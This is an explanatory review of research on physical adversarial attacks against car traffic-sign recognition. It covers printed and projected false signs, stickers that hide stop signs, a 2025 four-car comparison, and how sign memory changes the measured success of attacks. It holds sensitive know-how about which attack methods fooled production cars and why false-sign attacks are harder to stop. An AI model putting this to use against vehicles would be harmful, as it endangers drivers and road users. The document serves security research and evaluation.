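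The researchers who devised NDD printed 11 of these images on ordinary paper with an ordinary printer and showed them to the windshield cameras of a Tesla Model 3. Eight of the 11, or 73%, made a stop sign appear on the car's screen. The researchers had not optimized the images against the Tesla or any surrogate. The images worked less well at some distances, so the researchers doubted that the attack was an immediate threat to a fast-moving car, although they could not rule it out.

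The 73% comes from 11 images that the researchers picked because object detectors, especially YOLO v5, gave them high confidence scores, so it does not mean that about three quarters of NDD images would fool a Tesla. Ma and colleagues later generated their own NDD images and placed them in 1,000 simulated scenes. Images without the word "STOP" fooled eight academic detectors in only 15.3% of cases on average, and images with the word did so in 45.8%. *MAGIC* (2024), which proposes a different way to generate such images, also reports obstacles to using NDD in the real world.

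Some of the eight successful images might have looked like stop signs to people too, in which case the car's reading was reasonable and the images were just crude fakes. The researchers had not checked every image in their collection with people. However, they point out that the car reported stop signs for blue, purple and green images and for images with the wrong shape, which makes coincidence unlikely.

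Ma and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2025 using their own method, DiffSign, which combines a diffusion model with optimization on a surrogate model. They tested two production cars from leading brands, which they did not name as part of responsible disclosure. Because one car did not recognize stop signs, they focused on a false 5 km/h limit. They also tried a false "Children Crossing" warning on one of the cars.

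The printed posters stood directly in front of the car or off to the side. Ma and colleagues drove past ten times in each scenario while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. After each pass they moved the car away and made sure the sign had cleared from its memory, so that one detection could not count twice. The false signs appeared on the display in 97% of passes.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an appearing attack can work reliably on recent cars, but the tests took place on a single sunny afternoon. In separate tests with academic detectors, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. The false speed limit worked almost as well at night (96.6%) as in sunshine (97.7%). Because the car tests relied mainly on the speed limit, darkness might not have changed their results much, but nobody has confirmed this on the cars.

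Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about their images. Of these, 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign of the relevant type, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign, so most people would not mistake the false sign for a real one. Many might still find the image odd, since only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

### Comparing the tests

| Study | Product | Signs and method | Trials | Result |
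|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues (2019) | Unnamed car | Altered speed limits, screened on a television and printed | Several laps at 30 to 70 km/h | About 40% of the printed signs caused a false limit or a freeze |
| McAfee (2020) | Tesla Model S and Model X from 2016, with Mobileye EyeQ3 | 35 mph sign with four stickers, later one strip of tape | Repeated tests | Car read 85 mph |
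| *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) | Tesla with HW3 and a Mobileye device | Stop sign flashed on a digital billboard | Several display times | 0.42 seconds fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second the Mobileye device |
| Nassi and colleagues (2021) | Mobileye 630 PRO | Projected speed limits | 20 drives for each hour of the day in the light test; one drone demonstration | 100 milliseconds was enough; wrong colors worked and wrong shapes failed |
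| Jia and colleagues (2022) | Unnamed new car | Altered 40 km/h sign, with a hiding and a misclassification attack | One per attack | Car did not display 40 in either case |
| NDD test (2024) | Tesla Model 3 | Printed images from a diffusion model | 11 images, one try each | Eight images produced a stop sign on the screen |
| Ma and colleagues (2025) | Two unnamed cars | Printed false speed limit and "Children Crossing" signs | Ten passes per scenario | False sign appeared in 97% of passes |

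The percentages in the table measure different things. The 40% from Morgulis and colleagues and the 73% from the NDD test are both shares of signs, but the car passed each sign several times in the first test and saw each only once in the second. The 97% from Ma and colleagues is a share of passes, and it measures how reliably a few chosen signs work. A carmaker would want to know both how easy it is to find a working sign and how reliable such a sign is. An attacker mainly needs to know how reliable a sign is, because one reliable sign is enough.

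The number of trials matters most for reliability. Wang and colleagues note that the earlier studies of hiding and appearing attacks on commercial cars, FTE and NDD, tried each attack only once. A sign that works 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on a single try, so by the usual 95% standard, one success excludes only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten independent passes would exclude rates below about 74%, which makes the design Ma and colleagues used much more informative.

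However, a single success is more convincing for an appearing attack than for a hiding attack. Cars quite often miss a real sign but seldom report a stop sign when someone holds up a random picture. Eight stop sign reports from 11 odd-looking images are therefore hard to explain as ordinary errors, even though each image was tried only once. The hiding test by Jia and colleagues had a greater need for repetition and for more passes by the ordinary sign as a comparison.

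A slow car gets more images of a sign, which gives an appearing attack more chances to succeed and a hiding attack more chances to fail. Test conditions favored the attacker in two cases. The Mobileye 630 PRO approached the projections at only 25 km/h, and the Tesla in the NDD test did not have to drive past the images at all. Morgulis and colleagues tested the widest range of speeds, so their result is the best evidence in the table that altered signs can work in normal driving.

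None of these studies supports an estimate for cars in general. The only named products come from Tesla and Mobileye, and Tesla accounted for at most 3.8% of the cars with TSR sold in the United States in 2023, according to Wang and colleagues. Researchers are also more likely to publish a test that fooled a car than one that did not. The seven successes are good evidence that such errors are possible in several products, but they do not show how likely a particular car is to make them.

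### What newer hardware has changed

Two groups tried their attacks on both older and newer hardware, with different results. The phantom researchers fooled a Tesla again after moving to the newer HW3, according to Schneier on Security, but McAfee's tape did not fool a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. Mobileye had told McAfee that its more recent systems address the problem. The EyeQ3 result is therefore out of date for Mobileye's later cameras, though McAfee describes its test of the new camera as very limited. McAfee's researchers had worked out where to put the tape by trial and error on the old system, and a new search on the newer one might have found a different weakness.

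Tesla's hardware changed even more. By early 2020, its newest cars no longer used Mobileye technology, and McAfee wrote that they did not seem to recognize traffic signs at all. By that October, however, the phantom study had fooled a Tesla with HW3 using a false stop sign, and in 2024 the NDD images produced false stop signs on a Model 3. Dropping Mobileye removed the camera that McAfee had fooled but did not make Tesla's cars immune to false signs. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, had told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye.

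The older results still matter because cars with a vulnerable camera can stay in use for many years after new models switch to a different one. McAfee noted in 2020 that the vulnerable camera was still in a sizable number of Teslas and that the newest Mobileye platform would take a long time to spread.

Outsiders cannot tell whether newer hardware has fixed the weaknesses found in the unnamed cars, because anyone who wanted to repeat the tests would not know which model to buy or which supplier's camera to look for. This applies to the car tested by Morgulis and colleagues, the car that Jia and colleagues fooled in 2022 and the two cars in the 2025 test.

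## The 2025 comparison of four production cars

Wang and colleagues tried the same attacks on four production cars under the same conditions and presented the results in early 2025 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. Unlike tests on one car at a time, this comparison can show whether a sign that fools one product also fools another. Most of their signs had no effect on any car, but two designs hid a stop sign from one of the cars on every attempt.

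### The cars and the test site

The researchers borrowed or rented the cars. They list five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They tested four of these and added the fifth as a decoy because they had agreed with the companies to keep the cars anonymous. They call the tested cars C1, C2, C3 and C4.

The researchers first used ordinary signs to find out which types each car recognized. C1 recognized only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. This left five combinations of car and sign type to test.

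The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The researchers used a light meter to check that the brightness stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, which is full daylight. They placed stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs as US traffic law requires. Each run began about 50 meters from the sign, too far for the car to detect even an ordinary one. The car then drove past the sign at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof.

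The low speed probably made the attacks harder. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, so a camera recording 20 frames per second captures roughly 450 frames in which the system could detect the sign. At 35 mph, it would capture about 64. Some patterns that failed on the roof might work in ordinary traffic, although motion blur at higher speeds could also weaken them.

The weather, however, may have helped the attacker. Jia and colleagues had found that their hiding attack, FTE, worked best on sunny days.

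Testing on a roof also made it unlikely that map data affected the results. Maps would not normally include a stop sign or speed limit sign that researchers had just put up in a parking structure, so the cars must have read the ordinary signs with their cameras. On a public road, a car that also uses a map might display a sign that its camera missed, so an attack that works on the roof might fail at a mapped intersection.

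### Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs

Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only published hiding attacks that had transferred to another model in physical tests, and so were expected to have the best chance against a car. They rebuilt each attack in two versions, one with YOLO v5 as the surrogate and one with Faster R-CNN.

The 2025 comparison used ready-made detectors for stop signs and trained its own for speed limit signs. YOLO v5 scored 0.831 and Faster R-CNN 0.871 on mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. These scores are in line with earlier research, so the surrogate detectors were not unusually weak.

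The researchers combined three attacks with two surrogates to get six designs for each type of sign. Not every car recognized both types, so they tested five pairs of car and sign type, which made 30 combinations instead of 48. They ran each combination three times, for 90 runs with altered signs, and drove past the ordinary signs another 15 times.

The researchers scored each run by what the car displayed. An attack failed if the car showed the correct speed limit as it passed a speed limit sign, or showed a stop sign before passing it. Any other outcome counted as a successful attack, so a wrong speed limit would have counted the same as a blank display.

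This rule reflects a driver's needs much better than a count of video frames does, but it does not seem to set a minimum distance for a stop sign. If the display had shown the sign only a few meters before the car reached it, the attack would presumably have counted as a failure, even though a driver at normal speed would have had no time to brake. The researchers also did not measure whether the cars braked or changed speed, so the results cover only what the display showed.

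### Two designs fooled one car every time

The table shows the number of runs in which each attack succeeded. The cars displayed the correct sign in all 15 runs with ordinary signs.

| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, speed limit | C3, speed limit | C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
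| SIB | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were against C2's stop sign function. C2 had read the ordinary stop sign correctly all three times, so a general weakness at reading stop signs is unlikely to explain these successes.

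The overall rate depends partly on which functions the four cars had. Stop sign attacks succeeded in 2 of 12 combinations (17%) and speed limit attacks in 0 of 18, so the overall rate might have been higher if more of the cars had recognized stop signs. The overall rate is also a poor measure of the risk to an individual car. An attacker could hide a stop sign from C2 with either of the two successful designs, regardless of the failures on other cars.

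C2 read all the altered speed limit signs correctly, so a car can be vulnerable on one type of sign and resist the same attack methods on another. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune detection accuracy differently for different signs. The stop sign and speed limit designs also came from surrogate detectors with different training data, so another possible explanation is that the stop sign detectors were a better match for C2. They were evidently not a good match for every car, since C1 resisted all six stop sign designs.

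Whether an attack fooled C2 depended on the surrogate model used to design it, in a way that would have been hard to predict. RP2 succeeded only when designed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when designed on YOLO v5. If C2's network had resembled one of the surrogates, both successes would probably have come from that surrogate. A tester who had designed RP2 only on YOLO v5 and SIB only on Faster R-CNN would have found no weakness in C2.

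The published transfer rates were no better at predicting which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest rate of the three, at 18.9%, but fooled C2, while FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and failed in all 30 runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that Jia and colleagues' success with FTE on a 2021 car does not generalize to commercial cars.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues attacked only a detector with RP2, and did not know whether the method could defeat a complete system with further processing before and after the detector. On C2, a rebuilt version of RP2 kept the sign from appearing on the driver's display.

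### Why 6.67% and 51.6% are not comparable

Wang and colleagues compare their 6.67% with the original papers' average transfer rate of 51.6% and call the difference almost an order of magnitude. The 51.6% is the mean of the three published rates, which are based on video frames in which an academic detector missed the sign, while the 6.67% is the share of combinations in which a complete car failed to display the sign.

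A pattern can hide a sign in many images and still fail to keep it off the display if the car keeps detected signs in memory, as three of these four did. If a pattern hid the sign in 51.6% of the 450 images from a slow approach, the network would still detect it in about 218, and a short series of those detections could be enough to put the sign on the display.

Eykholt and colleagues had expected a real system to base its decisions on the majority of its predictions. Under that rule, a pattern that hides the sign in 51.6% of frames would narrowly succeed. Whether it would succeed against a particular car depends on how the car combines its readings, which cannot be determined from the average of the three published rates.

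The two figures also cover different signs. The published rates for RP2 and SIB come from stop signs and the rate for FTE comes from a speed limit sign, whereas 18 of the 30 combinations tested on the cars involved speed limit signs. The outdoor tests described earlier are a closer comparison. In those tests, Wang and colleagues showed academic detectors their own versions of the three attacks, using only stop signs, and the transfer rates averaged about 39%. On the cars, the stop sign attacks succeeded in 17% of combinations.

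The gap between 39% and 17% is much smaller than the gap between 51.6% and 6.67%, and it still comes from comparing results for frames with results for whole runs. The cars' networks may be harder to fool than academic ones, or the rest of the system may have corrected the networks' errors. The results do not show which explanation is right.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues also conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable than academic models, because two designs fooled C2 every time although the published transfer rates of both methods are below 50%. This argument rests on comparing the two best results on the most vulnerable function with averages from other studies. Across all six stop sign designs, C2 failed in a third of the runs, slightly below the 39% average for the academic detectors. C2's stop sign function is clearly vulnerable, but these figures do not establish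 that it is more vulnerable than a typical academic model.

### Do the results cover a third of US systems?

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. They calculate that at most 13.3 million vehicles sold that year had TSR, and the five candidate brands sold about 4.4 million vehicles.

The calculation includes all five brands, although the researchers tested cars from only four and listed the fifth as a decoy. Without the decoy, the share would be between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Publishing the exact figure would have helped readers identify the decoy, but the researchers could have given the lowest possible value, which would have supported the words "at least".

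Another problem with those words is that dividing by the largest possible number of cars with TSR gives a minimum share only if all 4.4 million vehicles from the five brands had TSR. Many may not have had it, because brands often offer it only on some models or trim levels. If half of the 4.4 million had TSR, and all the vehicles from other brands in the 13.3 million did, the five brands would account for only about 20% of cars with TSR. Wang and colleagues give a share of "at most" 3.8% for an earlier study that tested a Tesla, apparently from the same kind of calculation.

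More fundamentally, the estimate treats one model as representative of its whole brand, although a manufacturer can use different cameras, suppliers or software versions across models and model years. The test also covered only some functions, with stop sign results from two cars and speed limit results from three, so neither set applies to all the brands in the calculation.

The true share could also be higher than the brands' sales suggest, because several manufacturers may buy similar systems from the same supplier, and a weakness in one car might then exist in other brands. Outsiders cannot check this because the cars are anonymous. The 33.2% is therefore best understood as the market share of the brands the researchers chose their cars from. Even so, four recent models from popular brands are a much broader sample than earlier studies had, and the cars can be compared because they were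 tested under the same conditions.

### The university's announcement

In March 2025, UC Irvine (2025), where Wang did this work as a doctoral student, announced broader conclusions than the car tests support. It said the researchers had shown for the first time that multicolored stickers on stop or speed limit signs could confuse self-driving vehicles. But none of the speed limit attacks worked on any of the cars. The vehicles were ordinary consumer cars, and the test measured what they displayed to a human driver.

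The claim to be first is also doubtful, because Jia and colleagues had reported fooling a production car with altered speed limit signs in 2022. The announcement's narrower claim, that this was the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands, is easier to defend. Four cars is a small number, but earlier studies had tested only one or two.

The announcement also warned that such attacks could cause speeding and unintended emergency braking. These are reasonable concerns for a car that acts on the signs it reads, but the researchers observed neither effect. Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, cited Waymo's 150,000 autonomous rides per week and the millions of Teslas with Autopilot to explain why the security of such systems matters. The study did not include a robotaxi, and readers cannot tell whether it included a Tesla.

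According to UC Irvine, Wang said that anyone with common software, a computer with a graphics card and a color printer could foil these systems. That fairly describes the equipment needed to make the stickers but makes success sound much easier than it was. The researchers had to rebuild three attacks without the original code, and 28 of their 30 combinations failed, though the announcement does not mention those failures.

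The largest difference concerns false signs. The announcement said that attacks could make nonexistent signs "appear out of nowhere", but Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide real signs on the cars. Wang said that the cars' memory for signs makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected", a conclusion based on calculations and a separate experiment with ordinary signs.

The conclusion is still plausible. NDD images produced false stop signs on a Tesla's screen in 2024, and later in 2025 Ma and colleagues, whose team included Wang and Chen, made two production cars display false signs. But both studies used newer methods, and the older ones might have done much worse. In simulated scenes, Ma and colleagues found that SIB's false stop sign fooled YOLO v3, the model used to design it, in 98.6% of cases, but Faster R-CNN in 20.4% and YOLO v5 in only 0.5%. If a car never detects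 a false sign, its memory would not help the attacker.

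## How some cars remember a sign, and how that changes the measure of success

Three of the four cars in the 2025 comparison had spatial memorization. Wang and colleagues think it may be a major reason so few of their hiding attacks worked, since a single detection during the approach can be enough for the car to display the sign.

### Showing a sign and taking it away

The memory experiment used ordinary signs. The researchers parked the car, showed it a roadside sign ahead for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot and watched the display.

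The researchers looked for a different response with each type of sign. If a car remembers a stop sign, the icon stays on the display after the sign is gone and disappears as the car passes the place where the sign was. If it remembers a speed limit sign, the limit appears on the display as the car passes that place, even though the sign is gone.

The researchers combined two display times with three waiting times and ran each of the six conditions three times, making 18 runs for each combination of car and sign type.

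| Car | Runs in which it remembered the stop sign | Runs in which it remembered the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 18 | Does not recognize speed limits |
| C2 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| C3 | Does not recognize stop signs | 18 of 18 |
| C4 | Does not recognize stop signs | 18 of 18 |

The results are so uniform that they are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the longest wait was 60 seconds, and the car stood still during every wait, so the memory might still expire after several minutes or a certain distance. C1 might also have a short memory, because a car that forgets a sign after ten seconds would have failed every run.

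The experiment also doesn't show how quickly a car can store a sign, because one second was always enough and the researchers tried nothing shorter. The phantom study fooled two other products, a Tesla and a Mobileye device, with images shown for less than half a second, which suggests that the minimum could be well under a second. But that study measured how long an image had to be visible for the product to react, which may differ from the time needed to store a sign.

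### Why a speed limit appears only at the sign

Wang and colleagues found that the cars that recognized speed limits displayed a new limit once they were about halfway past the sign. If a car leaving a town displayed the higher limit as soon as the camera could read it, the driver would see the wrong number for the last few seconds in the town. Cruise control that follows the display might also speed the car up too early.

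By the time a car reaches a sign, the sign is out of its forward-facing camera's view. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) assume that the stop line at a stop sign leaves the camera's view when it is 4 meters away. At 25 mph, a car covers that distance in a little over a third of a second. To display a new speed limit as it reaches the sign, a car therefore has to store the reading and an estimate of the sign's position, at least briefly.

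That does not explain why three cars kept a sign for a full minute, though a memory that long would be useful in ordinary traffic. If a truck hides the sign while the driver is stopped in a queue, the car can still display the limit when the queue moves.

### How this differs from ordinary tracking

Most driving software already remembers objects briefly, because a tracker links detections of the same object across frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019; a different team from the one that developed FTE) explains that a tracker starts following an object after a set number of frames with a detection and drops it after a set number without one. With the paper's settings, which come from earlier research, a tracker running at 30 frames per second needs 6 frames with a detection to start a track and 60 frames without one, or two seconds, to drop it.

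Even this short memory makes hiding attacks much harder, because an attack has to succeed in 60 frames in a row to erase a tracked stop sign. If a pattern hides the sign from the detector in 98% of frames and the misses are independent, it has only about a 30% chance of hiding it for any given run of 60 frames.

Trackers differ in how long they keep an object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, or less than half a second at 20 frames per second. Wang and colleagues give about three seconds as the typical upper limit, and the sign memory they found lasted at least 20 times as long.

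The difference matters most when an attack works only at close range. Suppose a car detects a stop sign at 40 meters, but the pattern hides the sign once the car is within 30 meters. In slow traffic, an ordinary tracker would drop the sign before the car reached it, so the attack could succeed. A car with spatial memorization would keep the sign on the display.

### Deriving SysHA and SysAA

An average over all frames does not show whether an attack works throughout the car's approach to the sign. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which estimate system-level success from model-level results.

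Suppose that the recognition model can detect an ordinary sign from a distance d, that the car drives at speed v, and that it needs at least a time t to memorize a sign. During that time it travels a distance of v · t. The number of chances to memorize the sign is therefore:

m = d / (v · t)

A hiding attack has to succeed in all m of these stretches of road, or memory intervals. If the intervals are independent, its chance of success is the product of its success rates in each one. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every interval, so under the same assumption its chance of success is one minus the product of its failure rates.

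Researchers seldom measure an attack's success over stretches of exactly this length. They usually divide the approach into a few equal segments, such as 5 meters each, so the formulas spread the m intervals evenly over those segments:

SysHA = ∏ᵢ hᵢ^(d / (n · v · t))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^(d / (n · v · t))

- n is the number of measured segments, and i runs from 1 to n.
- hᵢ is the share of frames in segment i in which the hiding attack succeeds.
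- aᵢ is the share of frames in segment i in which the appearing attack succeeds.
- ∏ᵢ means that the terms for all n segments are multiplied together.
- The exponent d / (n · v · t) equals m / n, the number of memory intervals in each segment.

Take an approach with four segments and one memory interval in each, so that the exponent is 1. If an attack succeeds in 90%, 90%, 50% and 90% of frames, the mean is 80%. The two measures are:

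SysHA = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.3645, or about 36%

SysAA = 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9995, or 99.95%

The weak segment is the main reason the hiding attack's success rate is low. Raising the segment's rate from 50% to 90% would add only 10 points to the mean but would lift SysHA to about 66%. The same change would barely improve the appearing attack's success rate.

The results also depend on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. If the car in the example could memorize a sign in half the time, each segment would hold two memory intervals, and SysHA would fall from 36% to 13%. Driving at half the speed would have the same effect. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of t from 0.05 seconds (one frame at 20 frames per second) to one second.

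### How large the gap can be

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in every segment, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA, because the appearing attack needs to succeed in only one segment, while the hiding attack must succeed in all of them.

The size of the gap depends on the success rate and the number of intervals. With the same rate x in each of m intervals, it is:

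SysAA − SysHA = 1 − (1 − x)^m − x^m

Wang and colleagues calculated the gap for two to five intervals of one second, based on how long a sign usually stays in view. With five intervals, the gap peaks at 93.8 points when the rate is 50%, with SysAA at 96.9% and SysHA at 3.1%. It falls to about 41 points at a rate of 90% or 10%, and to zero at 0% and 100%. With two intervals, the peak is 50 points. Wang and colleagues sum up the gap as 93.8 points or more, but that is not a typical difference between the two kinds of attack.

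### Earlier attacks, scored again

Wang and colleagues then applied the measures to their outdoor tests of printed stop signs, covering both the model each original paper had attacked and the six other detectors.

| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames | SysHA or SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | Original model (YOLO v2) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding | Original model (YOLO v3) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
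| FTE, hiding | Original model (YOLO v5) | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2, hiding | Six others | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB, hiding | Six others | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding | Six others | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| SIB, appearing | Original model | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, appearing | Six others | 31.7% | 64.2% |

RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% because the attack worked much better at some distances than others. The detector missed the altered sign in almost every frame beyond 20 meters but found it in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 meters. The 6.6% figure averages results that vary widely with conditions. Putting RP2's six segment rates into the formula gives about 20% at 35 mph if the car needs a full second to memorize a sign, but about 1% at 25 mph if it needs half a second.

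Part of RP2's fall is unrelated to memory. Its six segment rates match those implied by the 2023 study of Wang, Luo and colleagues, who also filmed an ordinary stop sign. YOLO v2 missed the ordinary sign in every frame beyond 20 meters. Between 10 and 20 meters, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one, so the pattern reduced detection only within the last 10 meters.

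The frame average therefore includes failures that the detector would have made without RP2. Excluding distances beyond 20 meters lowers the average from 56.8% to 35.3%. SysHA hardly changes, because the failure rate at those distances is about 100% and multiplying by it makes almost no difference. About 21 points of the fall from the frame average to SysHA thus reflect the inflated average, and the remaining 29 or so are a fairer estimate of the effect of memory.

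SIB held up much better than RP2 and FTE. Its lowest rate in any segment was 56.6%, and its SysHA was 45.1%. If the formula is right and the attacker has full access to the model, a car with spatial memorization would still miss the sign in nearly half of all approaches. The falls in RP2 and FTE therefore don't show that memory makes hiding attacks harmless.

RP2 also has a higher SysHA against the six other detectors than against its own model, although its frame average against them is lower. The SysHA for the six is an average of their separate scores, so a few detectors that RP2 fooled for almost the whole approach could have raised it, even if RP2 was unlikely to fool the rest. That would resemble the results on the cars, where two designs fooled C2 every time and had no effect on the others.

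Which of SIB's two attacks is more effective depends on the measure. Measured by frames, the hiding attack looks three times as effective as the appearing attack on the original model. If the measure includes the car's memory of signs, the appearing attack is about twice as effective as the hiding attack on that model and about five times as effective on the other detectors.

The new measure also makes some technical improvements look less valuable. When Wang and colleagues added Zhao and colleagues' nested pattern to an RP2 false sign, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler sign already fooled the detector in every frame between 5 and 10 meters.

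Misclassification attacks would need another measure, since a car might first read 25 mph and then, closer to the sign, 45 mph. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at long range. If a later reading replaces it, the speed limit shown depends on the last segment. For a stop sign, the driver might see two signs alternate or appear together. Wang and colleagues describe these possibilities but did not test which applies to the cars.

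### Errors that are not independent

Both formulas multiply the rates, which assumes that success in one interval is independent of success in the next. This is doubtful for a printed sign, because the pattern, the light and the network stay the same throughout an approach. A detector that misses the sign at 20 meters will probably miss it at 19. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) makes the same point about learned detectors in general, whose errors tend to depend consistently on the sensor and the surroundings and can last long enough to limit the benefits of tracking.

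In the worked example, if nothing is known about how the errors in the four segments are related, the hiding attack's chance of success could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, compared with the 36% that the formula gives. It cannot exceed 50% because the attack succeeds only half the time in its weakest segment. The appearing attack's chance would be between 90% and 100%. Hiding is still harder than appearing, but the gap could be as small as 40 points instead of 64.

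The effect is greater with five segments at 50% each. If the attack works either in all five segments or in none, both measures should be 50%, and the 93.8-point gap between them shrinks to zero. Real errors are probably somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so SysHA is likely to be too low and SysAA too high.

Research on other driving tasks also suggests that how errors are spread over time deserves more attention than their average rate. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how developers can argue that a perception system is safe, calls for a separate formula for each set of conditions to connect errors in single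 frames to dangerous sequences of errors. SysHA uses the same formula for all conditions, from sunny streets to dark ones.

The formulas also use the share of frames in which an attack succeeds as if it were the chance of success over a whole memory interval. At 20 frames per second, a one-second interval contains 20 frames. Suppose that a hiding attack succeeds in 90% of them, independently. If one detection is enough to store the sign, the attack prevents storage during the interval only 12% of the time. If the car needs 15 detections in a row, as the roadworks system of Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues does, the attack prevents it almost every time. The formula gives 90% in both cases. A researcher would have to know the car's rule for accepting a sign to tell which case applies.

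For appearing attacks, this uncertainty is more serious because Wang and colleagues never tried one on the four cars. They calculated the high SysAA values from academic detectors, which may accept a false sign more or less readily than a car does. A car must also detect the false sign at least once before it can remember it. SIB's false stop sign had a 0.5% success rate against YOLO v5 in Ma and colleagues' simulated scenes, which would give a SysAA of only about 2.5% over five intervals.

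### When a detection comes too late

SysHA and SysAA count a detection in the last segment as much as one in the first. SysHA can therefore understate the danger of hiding a stop sign, which the driver or the car must detect early enough to brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues put the braking distance at 30 mph at about 15 meters. If a pattern hides the sign until a car at that speed is 10 meters away, the car cannot stop in time, but SysHA would still be close to zero because the car eventually detects and memorizes the sign.

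It can also overstate the danger of an appearing attack. Ma and colleagues found that SIB's false stop sign worked only within about 15 meters, even on the model it was designed to fool, while their own false sign worked from as far as 30 meters. They give SIB's short range as the main reason its sign caused no emergency stops in their driving simulations. Nested patterns and similar ways of extending an attack's range may therefore be more useful to an attacker than SysAA suggests, at least when the aim is to make the car brake.

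Detection timing matters less for speed limit signs. The car displays the limit only when it reaches the sign, so a detection in the last few meters can still be early enough. The measures suit speed limit signs better, but the re-scored attacks all involved stop signs.

When a car remembers signs, a defense against hiding attacks only has to recover the sign once, in any memory interval, but a defense against appearing attacks has to reject the false sign in every interval. Wang and colleagues therefore expect hiding attacks to be easier to defend against than they appear from frame averages, and appearing attacks to be harder.

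Recovering an attacked sign once may not be enough for a moving car, because the recovery can come too late for a safe stop. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on a defense against such attacks, describes simulations in which a car approaches a stop sign with an adversarial patch. It distinguishes stopping before the line, stopping on or slightly beyond it, and missing the sign. One version of the defense treats a lost sign as an attack only after tracking it and then losing it for a set number of frames. At high speed, the car gets fewer frames and travels farther while it waits, which leaves less distance for braking. A measure based only on whether the sign was ever detected would treat a safe stop and a late one alike.

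### Does memory explain why most attacks failed?

Wang and colleagues point out that SysHA averages 12.6% for the three attacks against other detectors, which is much closer to the overall success rate of 6.67% on the cars than the published transfer rates are. They take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the low rate on the cars. However, they calculated the 12.6% for speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the cars drove at 5 mph. At that speed, even the last 30 meters contain more than 13 one-second intervals, and SysHA would be about 0.001% with RP2's rates on YOLO v2.

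C1 is the clearest problem for this explanation because it resisted all six stop sign designs, even though it did not remember stop signs for even 20 seconds. Something else must have protected it, perhaps a better detector, a short-term tracker or training images that differed from those of the surrogates. The same factors could have protected the other cars too. The remaining 22 failed combinations all involved functions with spatial memorization, but that does not show that the attacks would have worked without memorization.

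C2 remembered stop signs in all 18 runs of the memory experiment, but two designs still hid the sign from it every time. This is compatible with the theory, since a car cannot remember a sign it never detected. At 5 mph, a pattern would need about a 98% chance of hiding the sign in each second of the last 30 meters to have an even chance of succeeding three times in a row, assuming each second is independent. The two designs must therefore have hidden the sign almost continuously, or at least kept the few remaining detections from reaching the display.

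C1 and C2 were the only cars that recognized stop signs, and the attacks succeeded on the one with the longer memory. This shows that memory is not needed to resist these attacks and does not guarantee resistance. Two cars with different detectors are far too few to suggest that memory makes hiding attacks easier.

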